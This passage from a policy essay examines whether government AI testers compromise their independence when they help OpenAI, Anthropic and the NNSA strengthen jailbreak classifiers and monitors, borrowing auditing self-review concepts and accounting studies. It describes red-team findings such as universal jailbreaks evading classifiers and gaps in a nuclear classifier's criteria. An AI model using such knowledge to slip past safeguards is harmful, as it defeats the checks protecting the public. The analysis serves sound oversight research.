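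OpenAI gave the institute things no ordinary attacker would have, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models, which have certain guardrails removed. The testers could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which is the reasoning a monitor writes out before it flags a conversation. OpenAI switched off some protections so the testers could attack others separately, and it stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

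In each round of work, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the institute's results. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to fixes in policy enforcement, and some to extra training for its classifiers. The institute also found gaps in the product's configuration that could let harmful material through without any moderation, and OpenAI closed some of them.

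On this account, UK AISI stayed on the evaluating side of the SEC's line, because it found the faults and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI is less clear about the meetings, which it says helped the teams "better understand and address specific issues". Helping engineers understand an issue is part of reporting it, but helping them address it could mean either that the testers explained their attack again until an engineer saw the problem, or that testers and engineers sketched a new filter together. The auditing rules would treat these very differently, and only minutes of the meetings could show which happened.

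GAO's warning about ongoing monitoring may also apply to UK AISI's work with OpenAI. OpenAI says the collaboration was not tied to any one launch and was meant to improve the safeguards continuously. If OpenAI's engineers came to rely on the weekly attacks to learn whether a change had worked, UK AISI was doing part of OpenAI's quality control. Three months of testing before two releases probably doesn't amount to that, but several years of the same arrangement might.

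OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had discovered to improve its monitoring system, and measured the system against the same set. The institute supplied some of the validation, so this part of the work was co-development, although it may only have meant to report faults.

### The two testers and Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company's work with CAISI and UK AISI began as consultations and became a continuing partnership over about a year. Each tester attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

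The testers again had deep access. They received prototypes of safeguards before release, both unprotected and fully protected models, documents describing the safeguards' architecture and known weaknesses, and Anthropic's detailed rules on forbidden requests. They could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt as they worked, which helped them refine their attacks. The teams were in daily contact during critical phases.

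The testers found several kinds of weakness before and after release. One finding, a universal jailbreak they built that evaded Anthropic's standard detection, had an unusually large effect. Anthropic restructured the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the jailbreak, rather than blocking only that jailbreak.

The extent of the redesign doesn't show whether the testers shaped it, because reporting a single fault can lead a developer to redesign the whole system. If the testers demonstrated the jailbreak and Anthropic worked out the new architecture, the testers only reported a fault, and the case is clear under the SEC's line. If they discussed possible architectures during what Anthropic calls "technical deep-dives" and favoured one that their attack couldn't beat, they shaped the design. Anthropic writes that the discovery "prompted" the restructuring,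 which fits the first possibility better but doesn't rule out the second.

Anthropic also writes that testers could "evaluate and iterate on protection systems" before launch. "Iterate" might mean attacking successive versions of a system or helping to revise it, and a certifier's independence could depend on which of these it does.

Anthropic mostly credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying whether they were British or American, which makes it harder to tell which agency could still act as an independent reviewer. If only UK AISI had found the jailbreak that led to the new architecture, CAISI could review that architecture independently, but if both had worked on it, neither could. To tell these cases apart, developers and testers would have to record who found and suggested what, starting before anyone knew which agency might later certify the safeguard.

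The testers also gave Anthropic advice that went beyond particular faults and came close to supplying criteria. They gave their views on evidence requirements, monitoring models after release and responding quickly to problems. They also helped identify where Anthropic needed more evidence to support its threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and how.

### Collaborations in 2026

Xander Davies's account of his team's work shows that testing in rounds continued in 2026. By May, UK AISI had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In October it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told reporters that this included testing the safeguards (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister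 says*). Neither article gives enough detail to show whether the testers recommended repairs.

The institute has also worked on other kinds of safeguard. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July post about stress-testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI, in the United States, had completed more than 40 model assessments by May, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements with it. An assessment need not involve any advice, so the number is little evidence of how involved CAISI is in repairs.

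Unlike the 2025 collaborations, Microsoft's agreements with both testers, also from May, concern the tests themselves. Microsoft and CAISI are to develop evaluation frameworks, datasets and workflows together, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. With UK AISI, Microsoft is to research methods for testing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The institute confirmed this in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

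This reverses the usual self-review worry, because the developer helps build the test rather than the tester helping build the safeguard. If CAISI later tested a Microsoft model with the shared datasets, it wouldn't be judging its own safeguard, but Microsoft would know what to expect. Microsoft also intends to apply what it learns from the partnerships to how it designs its systems. That is a sensible use of research, but it would make the shared tests less informative about Microsoft's models than about other developers' models.

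The British government presents both roles as achievements. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's work as strengthening safeguards in real systems and, in the same sentence, as giving the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI.

### A tester who checks its own reported fault

If the red-teamer reports the bedtime-story trick, suggests no fix, and returns a week later only to check whether the trick still works, they are judging the bakery's own repair, which looks like plain evaluation. Software companies have long relied on outsiders in this way, and a person who reports a bug isn't thought to have written the patch. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have compared reports of safeguard bypasses to reports of ordinary software flaws, and welcomed the bug bounty programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic,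 which reward outsiders for finding faults (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*).

A retest can miss part of a fault if the red-teamer described it too narrowly. They may have reported that the chatbot leaks recipes in stories about grandmothers. The bakery blocks those stories, the red-teamer tries one again, and the chatbot declines. A story about a grandfather would still have revealed the gingerbread recipe. The repair and the check both depend on the red-teamer's description, so they both miss whatever it leaves out.

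Anthropic's restructured safeguards illustrate the difference. If the testers had retried exactly the same jailbreak, it would presumably have failed whether Anthropic had made a quick patch or rebuilt the architecture, so they could not have told from the result which Anthropic had done.

A tester can therefore safely confirm that a particular attack no longer works on a particular version. The self-review threat is close to zero there, because the tester has no stake in the repair and someone else can easily reproduce the result. To confirm that the whole kind of attack no longer works, the tester has to rely on its earlier judgement of what kind it was. A second tester who had seen only the repaired safeguard, not the original report, might think of the grandfather.

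### Attacks that the developer uses again

Now suppose the red-teamer hands over a list of 80 tricks that worked. The bakery trains its classifier on them, and in June the red-teamer tests the classifier with the same 80 tricks and 20 new ones. The classifier blocks 95 percent of the old tricks (76) and 60 percent of the new ones (12), for a total of 88 out of 100. But it blocks only 60 out of 100 tricks that customers invent themselves.

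If *s* is the share of old attacks in the test, and the classifier blocks old attacks at rate *a* and new ones at rate *b*, the test overstates protection against new attacks by *s*(*a* − *b*), which here is 0.8 × 35, or 28 percentage points. The error is zero if every attack is new or if the classifier blocks old and new attacks equally well. The tester can choose to use only new attacks, but can only find out whether the classifier blocks both kinds equally well by trying new ones.

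This can happen even if the bakery doesn't train on the tricks. It might build five versions of its classifier, test each against the red-teamer's list and keep the best. The winner will have done well partly by luck with those particular tricks, so its score will overstate how good it is. OpenAI used UK AISI's jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it, and either use can inflate a later score on the same jailbreaks. Anthropic was using a jailbreak from the testers' automated attack system to improve its safeguards. Both companies were right to use the attacks, since the point of finding an attack is to stop it. But a later test built from those attacks would mostly show that the companies had responded to them.

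NIST mentions a version of this problem in its account of a red-teaming competition studied with the security company Gray Swan. Models are becoming robust to known, fixed attacks, which NIST calls a key challenge for benchmarking. Attacks developed against the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the same holds between early and late versions of one safeguard, attacks that beat an early prototype will be a poor test of the finished product, even if nobody trained the safeguard on them. This is an extrapolation, because the competition compared different models.

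FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, showed in July 2026 what a test built from known attacks can establish. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

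The failures are strong evidence, because the techniques were public and other developers had already defended against them. The two clean results are weaker evidence, because testing old attacks can't replace having people invent new ones. FAR.AI calls the accompanying standard "a floor, not a ceiling", and built it entirely from defences that developers already use (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). The UK AISI team that got past the newest ChatGPT's safeguards in about six hours that spring was free to invent its own attacks. The two tests may have involved different versions of OpenAI's models, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

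Much of the flattering result comes from reusing the same attacks, not from self-review. A private firm that had never met the developer would also get 88 out of 100 if it borrowed the red-teamer's list, while the red-teamer would get an accurate result by inventing 100 new tricks.

But in practice, people tend to invent tricks that resemble their old ones. The bakery's red-teamer likes storytelling, so the new list may consist of lullabies and fairy tales, which a classifier trained on bedtime stories handles well. Automated attacks could make this worse, because a program that produced last year's jailbreaks may produce similar ones this year. UK AISI published such a program's method in February 2026, so developers can now prepare for it. A tester also has to judge whether its new attacks differ enough from its old ones, which is a real case of self-review.

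A held-out test, one that neither the developer nor its advisers have seen, avoids both problems. NIST took a step in this direction in July 2026 when it launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Old attacks are still useful for checking that a fault hasn't come back, but the tester has to report those results separately from the results for new attacks, so that a reader sees 95 and 60 instead of a combined 88.

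### A tester who advises on evidence

In the third hard case, the red-teamer never suggests a repair. The bakery asks how much testing would show that its recipes are safe, and the red-teamer answers that forty hours of failed attacks should be enough. The bakery pays for forty hours, every attack fails, and the red-teamer then has to decide whether the recipes are safe.

The red-teamer hasn't worked on the classifier, so a rule that covers only those who designed or implemented the system doesn't apply to them. Yet they can hardly reject the evidence as too thin without admitting that forty hours was bad advice. A flaw in the standard is also harder to notice than a flaw in the classifier, because someone may come across a recipe the classifier failed to block, but nobody would discover by chance that the forty hours should have been four hundred.

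The testers' advice to Anthropic on evidence requirements could be of this kind, depending on how specific it was. Testers who tell a company that it has no evidence about one sort of attacker are only reporting a gap, but if they also say which experiment would fill it and what result would be good enough, they are largely setting the pass mark.

UK AISI also gives such advice in public. In February 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In May it published an example of a safety case for these safeguards, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out a plan to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute added that it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers.

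GAO's view that an audit body can generally write criteria for wide use without losing its independence favours the public version. Rival developers, academics and foreign governments can all read a published standard and complain that it is too lenient, whereas a developer that receives lenient advice in private has no reason to complain. If UK AISI later certified models against a standard it had helped write, the self-review threat would remain, because the institute would be slow to see its own mistakes in the standard. But other people could point them out, and the institute would not have given any developer special help to pass.

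Public criteria can still turn into private ones. If a best-practice document asks for "adequate" testing, a developer might ask the tester what that means for its new classifier, and the tester's answer would then matter more than the document.

### Does any useful feedback make the next review a self-review?

These cases suggest an argument that would disqualify almost every experienced tester:

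1. A self-review threat exists when assessors judge something they helped to produce.
2. If a developer changes a safeguard because of a tester's finding, the tester has helped to produce the changed safeguard.
3. So a tester who has ever reported a useful fault faces a self-review threat the next time it assesses that safeguard.

On this argument, a tester could keep its independence only if nobody acted on its reports, which is an odd thing to require of a tester. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi (2005) raised a similar concern about auditors in *Implications of Section 201 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act*. They argued that the ban on combining audits with consulting limits how much an auditor can tell a client about what it has learned, since telling too much may lead the auditor to audit its own work. They asked whether companies could still correct the anomalies an audit uncovered without paying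 somebody else to repeat the effort. They also feared that the ban could hold back continuous auditing, a fairly close equivalent of testers' weekly attacks on a prototype, in which the auditor checks a company's records as they accumulate.

The argument's second step is wrong to treat causing a change as producing it, as the example of the burglar under the skylight shows. A tester who reports only that an attack works has made no claim about the repair. If the repair fails, the earlier report is still true, and the tester can report the failure without admitting a mistake. The argument succeeds only if the tester's feedback includes a judgement that a later failure would prove wrong, such as "this filter will stop it" or "this much testing is enough".

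Developers can also argue more broadly that they decide on every repair, so the safeguards remain their own work. Anthropic's choice to rebuild its architecture when it could have blocked one jailbreak supports this. The testers' lack of power supports it too, because a developer that is free to ignore their advice is making a real decision when it follows that advice. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when UK AISI and a company disagree about safety.

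But authorship is a matter of degree, and some reports leave the developer little to decide. If a tester reports that harmful material gets past moderation through one particular setting, the repair is more or less to close that setting. This does no great harm, because the repair is simple and anyone can check it. The defence that the developer decides on the repair is weaker when the tester's advice is complicated and the developer can't judge it, as may happen when it rests on secret knowledge about weapons.

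It also fits machine learning less well than it fits ordinary software. When someone reports a bug in an accounting program, an engineer reads the report and writes new code. But when a developer adds a tester's attacks to a classifier's training data, the classifier learns directly from them what to block. The developer still chooses which examples to use and how to train on them, but the tester has supplied some of the material. GAO's rule against making more than insignificant changes to source code wouldn't apply, because adding training data doesn't change the source code. An auditing rule for classifiers would need to cover training data as well.

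The defence would also weaken if the testers began to certify models. At present a developer can reject UK AISI's suggestions and do something else. If it needed the institute's certificate before it could sell a model, it would be unwise to ignore those suggestions, even if they were formally optional. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer would usually have no choice. The NSA would then be the main designer of any repair it specified, and the developer's role would be closer to carrying out that design.

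## A nuclear classifier built to the tester's own criteria

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is the clearest documented case of co-development. Anthropic calls it "co-developed" and describes what each side contributed, so less is left to guesswork than with OpenAI's weekly meetings. The NNSA supplied the criteria, and a tester's own mistakes are hardest to see when it is involved in this way.

### How the two sides built it

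The NNSA started as an ordinary red-teamer. In April 2024 it began testing whether people could use Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found.

After a year of this, the two sides began working on a safeguard. The NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

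Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They therefore tested it on invented conversations. As Anthropic describes it, the company generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, from the NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier in response to the NNSA's feedback, and they repeated the cycle.

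The NNSA doesn't seem to have written any code, and Anthropic decided how to build the classifier and whether to use it. But the classifier applies the NNSA's criteria for a dangerous conversation. If the NNSA later reported on how well the classifier protects the public, it would be close to GAO's example of an auditor that designs a system and then reports on how well it works.

### What the test figures mean

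Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic did not say what share of the test prompts were harmful, but we can calculate from its other figures that it was roughly 73%. The classifier flagged no benign prompts, so all of its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives about 0.73.

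A test with 316 prompts, for example, would produce all three of Anthropic's figures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All prompts | 219 | 97 | 316 |

The 96% accuracy reported in the news is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test. A program that labelled every prompt as harmful would have scored 73%. If only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier, with the same error rates, would have scored 99.5%.

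The absence of false positives is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic wrote that this result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". But a classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 85. Small error rates matter here because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

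It is also unclear whether Anthropic had already used the test prompts to develop the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used them to train the classifier as well as to test it, while Anthropic itself mentions only testing. Even by Anthropic's account, it adjusted the classifier after seeing the results and then tested it again. If any of the final prompts had appeared in an earlier round, the score would be too high, for the same reason that reusing old jailbreaks makes a safeguard look stronger than it is.

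### Why the test could not find a gap in the criteria

Suppose the bakery asks its red-teamer how to spot customers trying to steal the gingerbread recipe. The red-teamer lists three signs: questions about ingredients, quantities and oven temperatures. The bakery builds a classifier from the list. It then asks the red-teamer for some sample questions, invents 300 more like them, and runs the classifier on them. The red-teamer checks the labels, and the classifier scores 95%.

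The next week, a rival baker asks the chatbot which wholesaler delivers the ginger, how many sacks arrive each month and how many gingerbread men the shop sells. He uses the answers to calculate how much ginger goes into each one. The classifier doesn't block his questions because none of them was on the list, and the test didn't reveal this gap because nobody had written a question like his.

This is circular validation, which means testing a system against the criteria used to build it. Such a test can show that the system departs from the criteria, but not that the criteria are incomplete. Here, the NNSA's judgement shaped the indicators, the examples behind the test prompts and the check on the labels. The 94.8% therefore measures how often the classifier agreed with the NNSA that a prompt was harmful.

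The test was still useful, because Anthropic's engineers could have misunderstood the list or built a poor classifier, and the test would probably have revealed it. The classifier's 5.2% miss rate shows that it could fail.

To see how much a gap might matter, suppose that a fifth of all dangerous conversations fall outside the indicators and that the classifier catches none of these. (This fraction is invented, and the real share could be much smaller or larger.) Out of 1,000 dangerous conversations, 800 would fall inside the indicators, and the classifier would catch 94.8% of those, or about 758. Its true detection rate would be about 76%, but the test would still show 94.8% because it contains no prompts that fall outside the indicators.

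More generally, if *g* is the share of dangerous conversations outside the indicators and *c* is the rate at which the classifier catches those anyway, the true detection rate is:

(1 − *g*) × 94.8% + *g* × *c*

The classifier might catch some of them, since an AI system can recognise things that resemble its examples. If it caught half, the true detection rate would be about 86%. But the test doesn't estimate *g* or *c*, and running more rounds wouldn't help. If Anthropic and the NNSA had continued until they agreed on every prompt, the true detection rate in the first example would have risen only from 76% to 80%.

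The indicators might have a gap for at least two reasons. The first is that the NNSA wrote a list it was allowed to share, so it may have left out signs that would themselves reveal something classified. The NNSA would then know about the gap but might not be free to describe it, even to Anthropic.

The second is that a dangerous conversation may not look like one about weapons development. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the AI developers' industry body, reports on workshops with nuclear security experts and argues that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting high-quality nuclear material, with hazardous knowledge less of a bottleneck. Someone planning a theft might ask an AI model to piece together a facility's layout from public documents, or to write a convincing email to one of its guards. Only the NNSA and Anthropic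 know whether the indicators cover such requests, and it may be reasonable to leave them to another safeguard. But a certificate reading "protected against nuclear misuse" would suggest to most readers that some safeguard covers them.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The deployment produced evidence that did not depend on the NNSA's examples, though Anthropic gives no numbers for it.

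The most encouraging evidence came by accident, when the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers were using in routine tests. The red-teamers did not know the classifier existed, so they could not have written prompts to suit it. This makes the result better evidence than another round of the original test.

However, Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts the classifier missed. The red-teamers also weren't trying to evade a nuclear classifier, so the result reveals little about how it would perform against someone who is. And they were unlikely to ask questions that would expose a gap in the NNSA's list unless they happened to know things about nuclear weapons that the list omitted. The result suggests that the classifier can recognise suspicious prompts written by someone new, but it provides little evidence that the indicators are complete.

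When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that invented ones don't capture.

The test had a gap on the benign side, which ordinary users found. It would be surprising if the harmful side had none, but a gap there would be much harder to find. When the classifier wrongly flags a conversation, a reviewer notices that it is about the news, but a harmful conversation that the classifier misses looks like all the others it didn't flag. Anthropic's second system can't catch these misses because it reviews only what the classifier has already flagged.

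Anthropic could look for dangerous conversations the classifier missed by having people read a random sample of unflagged nuclear conversations. The sample would need to be large, because dangerous conversations are rare, and the readers would need to know what to look for. The people who know this best work for the NNSA, which can't freely read Anthropic's users' conversations. Another way to look for misses would be a held-out test by nuclear experts who had never seen the indicators.

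### Can Anthropic judge what it was given?

In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra criticise AI companies' involvement in nuclear matters. They mainly object to the use of AI to write licensing documents for nuclear power plants, but some of their arguments are also relevant to the classifier.

They argue that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. Anthropic could decide whether to use the list of indicators, but if this argument is right, it probably couldn't judge whether the list was correct or notice if an indicator was missing.

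Anthropic's lack of nuclear expertise is also a reason for the NNSA to help. The company would have written a worse list on its own, and users are presumably safer with an incomplete classifier than with none. But the same lack of expertise means that somebody other than Anthropic has to check the NNSA's help.

Khlaaf and Guerra also warn that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will retain some of it, and that attackers can extract such data just by observing the model's predictions. This makes it less attractive to give Anthropic a fuller and more secret list, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. If the bakery's classifier ignored questions about cinnamon and cloves but blocked any about cardamom, a rival who asked about enough spices could work out that the gingerbread contains cardamom. A classifier built from secret indicators could reveal them similarly, so the NNSA may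 have been right to keep its list short, even though the classifier would catch less.

Their broadest claim is that attackers can get around any guardrail. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models suggests that doing so has at least become harder. The nuclear test neither supports nor refutes the claim, because Anthropic describes its test prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and an attacker would disguise the request, as the red-teamer did with the bedtime story.

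### What other developers have done with the method

Anthropic hoped other companies would use its work as a blueprint, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily implement the tool. Anthropic also promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

The forum's update of January 2026 is more cautious. It links to Anthropic's account and says developers could use classifiers that flag keywords, but it reports no new results from the NNSA's method and names no other company that has adopted it. Experts at the forum's workshops said progress was hard without nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information, so the forum concentrated on the security of civilian facilities and materials. It also wants to develop tests that need no classified information. Such tests could be useful to a certifier, because people who had never worked with the NNSA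 could write and run them.

Wider adoption would protect more users, but it would also spread the self-review threat. If five developers built classifiers from the same indicators, the NNSA would be reviewing its own criteria at all five. Any gap in those criteria would be in all five classifiers, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

### What the NNSA could still certify

Despite its part in the classifier, the NNSA is still qualified to make some judgements about Claude. It could credibly certify that a particular version of the classifier agrees with the NNSA's indicators on a particular set of prompts, because that claim is about Anthropic's engineering and the NNSA is the authority on what its indicators mean.

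The NNSA could also report on whether Claude could help build a weapon if it had no safeguards. Somebody has to find this out before a developer adds any. The NNSA was doing so before it wrote the indicators, and Anthropic says the agency still does. If the NNSA tested Claude without the classifier and found that it offered no useful help, the agency would not be judging its own work.

Criticism of the classifier from the NNSA would be even more credible. If the NNSA announced that the classifier was missing a whole category of dangerous questions, it would be admitting that its own list was incomplete, and outsiders would have little reason to suspect it of favouring Anthropic.

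The tester could not credibly certify alone that the indicators are complete, or that the classifier makes Claude safe against nuclear misuse, which requires complete indicators. It would also have trouble declaring a 5.2% miss rate good enough, since it helped refine the classifier that produced that rate. Other governments would most want to rely on these claims under a treaty, but they might not be able to check them for themselves. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that Anthropic responded by disabling them for all customers.

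A second reviewer would be hard to find. The Department of Energy's national laboratories have the right knowledge, but they also helped develop the classifier. In 2024 Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation. If few others have comparable knowledge, Anthropic had more reason to ask the NNSA for help, but it will also be harder to find anyone else to check the result.

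## Does past involvement distort an auditor's judgement?

Auditing rules are based on the assumption that people are poor judges of their own work. Researchers have tested this for decades, mostly on accountants, but their results are less conclusive than the rules suggest.

### Four ways to miss your own mistake

Suppose the bakery's accountant, auditing the sales in December, finds that her own spreadsheet counts gingerbread twice. She may be tempted to correct the formula quietly instead of telling the bank. This reluctance to admit an error arises only once she knows about it.

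Three other distortions could stop her from finding it at all. She may wrongly remember testing the gingerbread formula in March, when she tested only the fudge formula. She may still have a blind spot from when she designed the spreadsheet. If she believed in March that telephone orders never go through the till, she would have added the two figures together, and in December the same belief would lead her to judge the total correct. Or she may test the spreadsheet too little because she thinks she knows it, spending one of her ten hours on it and the other nine in the stockroom, which she has never seen.

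Written notes from March would correct the false memory, and a fixed number of hours for the spreadsheet would prevent the skimping. The blind spot is harder to fix because she would work through any checklist with the same wrong idea about telephone orders.

Suppose a careful check misses 30% of mistakes. If a second, equally careful person checks independently, only 9% of the mistakes survive both checks (0.3 × 0.3). But if the accountant does both checks and a blind spot makes them miss the same mistakes each time, 30% survive. In general, if the first check misses a share *m* of the mistakes and the second misses a share *r* of those, a share *m* × *r* remains. Self-review can raise *r* even if the accountant is as careful and honest as anyone else.

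### What the fee studies measure

Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, so many researchers have studied the fees auditors receive. The SEC's rules of 2000 made American companies disclose what they paid their auditors for the audit and for other services in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. Researchers could then test whether companies that bought more non-audit services had less reliable accounts.

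In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson looked for two signs that managers had manipulated reported profits: profits that only just met or beat stock market analysts' forecasts, and large discretionary accruals. An accrual is an entry for income or costs recorded before the cash changes hands. If the bakery sells gingerbread houses to a hotel on credit, it has to estimate how much the hotel will pay, and an optimistic estimate raises this year's profit. Researchers use a statistical model to predict how large a company's accruals should be, and call the difference between the actual and predicted amounts discretionary.

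Companies that paid more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, while those that paid more for the audit itself showed less. If auditors were simply lenient with clients who paid well, companies with high audit fees should also have shown more of both signs, although a higher audit fee may pay for more checking. The working-paper version, *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality* (2002), used proxy statements filed between 5 February and 15 June 2001 and found no link between non-audit services and meeting other profit targets.

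The same researchers found that share prices tended to do worse on the day of disclosure when non-audit fees were unexpectedly high. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, they saw this as "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a greater risk of poor audits.

A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence*, challenged all of these findings. The accruals results changed when they adjusted accruals for each company's performance. They found no statistically significant link between auditors' fees and meeting analysts' forecasts, and their tests of share prices also gave different results.

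The adjustment matters because a bakery whose sales double will have many more unpaid invoices and may also need more advice. Researchers who ignore that growth could mistake the invoices for signs of manipulation and blame the advice. The original finding may still be right, but a result that depends so much on how researchers measure accruals is weak support for a ban.

Even if Frankel and his colleagues were right, their study would be weak evidence about self-review. Non-audit fees include payments for work that the auditor will never check, and the researchers read their results as a sign of an economic bond between auditor and client, which is a self-interest threat.

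A better test separates the services that auditors later have to review from the rest. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, did this by comparing companies from 1995 to 2000 that had restated their accounts (corrected figures they had already published) with similar companies that hadn't. Companies that paid their auditors to design financial information systems or do internal audit work were not significantly more likely to restate. These are two of the services that Congress banned in 2002, and both would usually leave auditors reviewing their own work.

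Kinney and colleagues found that restatements were somewhat more common among companies that paid their auditors more for unspecified services. Restatements were less common among those that paid more for tax services, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work. Larger companies accounted for most of these patterns.

This is the best archival evidence against a strong self-review effect, but restatements are an imperfect measure of it. A company restates its accounts only after somebody finds an error. If the bakery's accountant misses the double count, the bakery may never correct its sales figures, and a researcher would classify its accounts as sound. Bad self-review could therefore produce fewer restatements. Some errors would probably still come to light, because new auditors, regulators and employees find them too. The companies may also have differed in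 other ways, since some had voluntarily stopped buying services that the law still allowed their auditors to sell them.

Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who co-wrote the study, had served on an official panel on audit effectiveness. In a Cato Institute article, she and a fellow panel member criticised the SEC for implying that high non-audit fees alone show a lack of independence. Her professorship was named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the firms with most to lose from a ban. That is a reason to read the study carefully, but it also reported the result for unspecified services, which was inconvenient for the firms.

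Later work suggests that researchers may have been studying the wrong fees, those clients were already paying rather than those they might pay later. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) point out that before 2002, accounting firms pressed their partners to sell more services to audit clients, and that clients buying few services had the most room to buy more. They argue that the danger to audit quality came from clients in this group that went on to increase their purchases. A 2015 summary of the research, *Does Selling Non-Audit Services Impair Auditor Independence*, presents this as new evidence that selling such services can impair independence, and says that earlier studies had largely found no harm from high current fees.

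If the prospect of future fees distorts an audit, that distortion can't come from self-review. An auditor who hopes to sell a bakery a payroll system next year hasn't built it yet, so the auditor has none of their own work to check.

Researchers also disagree about whether non-audit fees always do harm. One researcher, who published a paper in 2022, argues in a note for the European Accounting Association that non-audit work can give auditors an incentive to put more effort into the audit. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) used internal assessments of how well auditors had done their work and found no average link between quality and total non-audit fees. Those assessments are closer to the auditor's judgement than share prices or accruals are, although the assessors can have blind spots too.

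*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services*, an older review of about forty years of research, found "no smoking gun evidence" that non-audit services cause audit failures. The later studies do not overturn that conclusion for the services that auditors end up reviewing. But the review also found that non-audit services can make auditors look less independent, and that companies paying their auditors large non-audit fees had significantly lower share prices. So the evidence that these services harm the appearance of independence is stronger than the evidence that they harm independence itself.

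### Experiments on internal auditors

Experiments can vary an auditor's past involvement while holding everything else constant, which fee studies can't do. Internal auditors are especially useful subjects because their position is fairly close to a government tester's. They are employees who check their own organisation's procedures, and they earn no consulting fees from the departments they advise.

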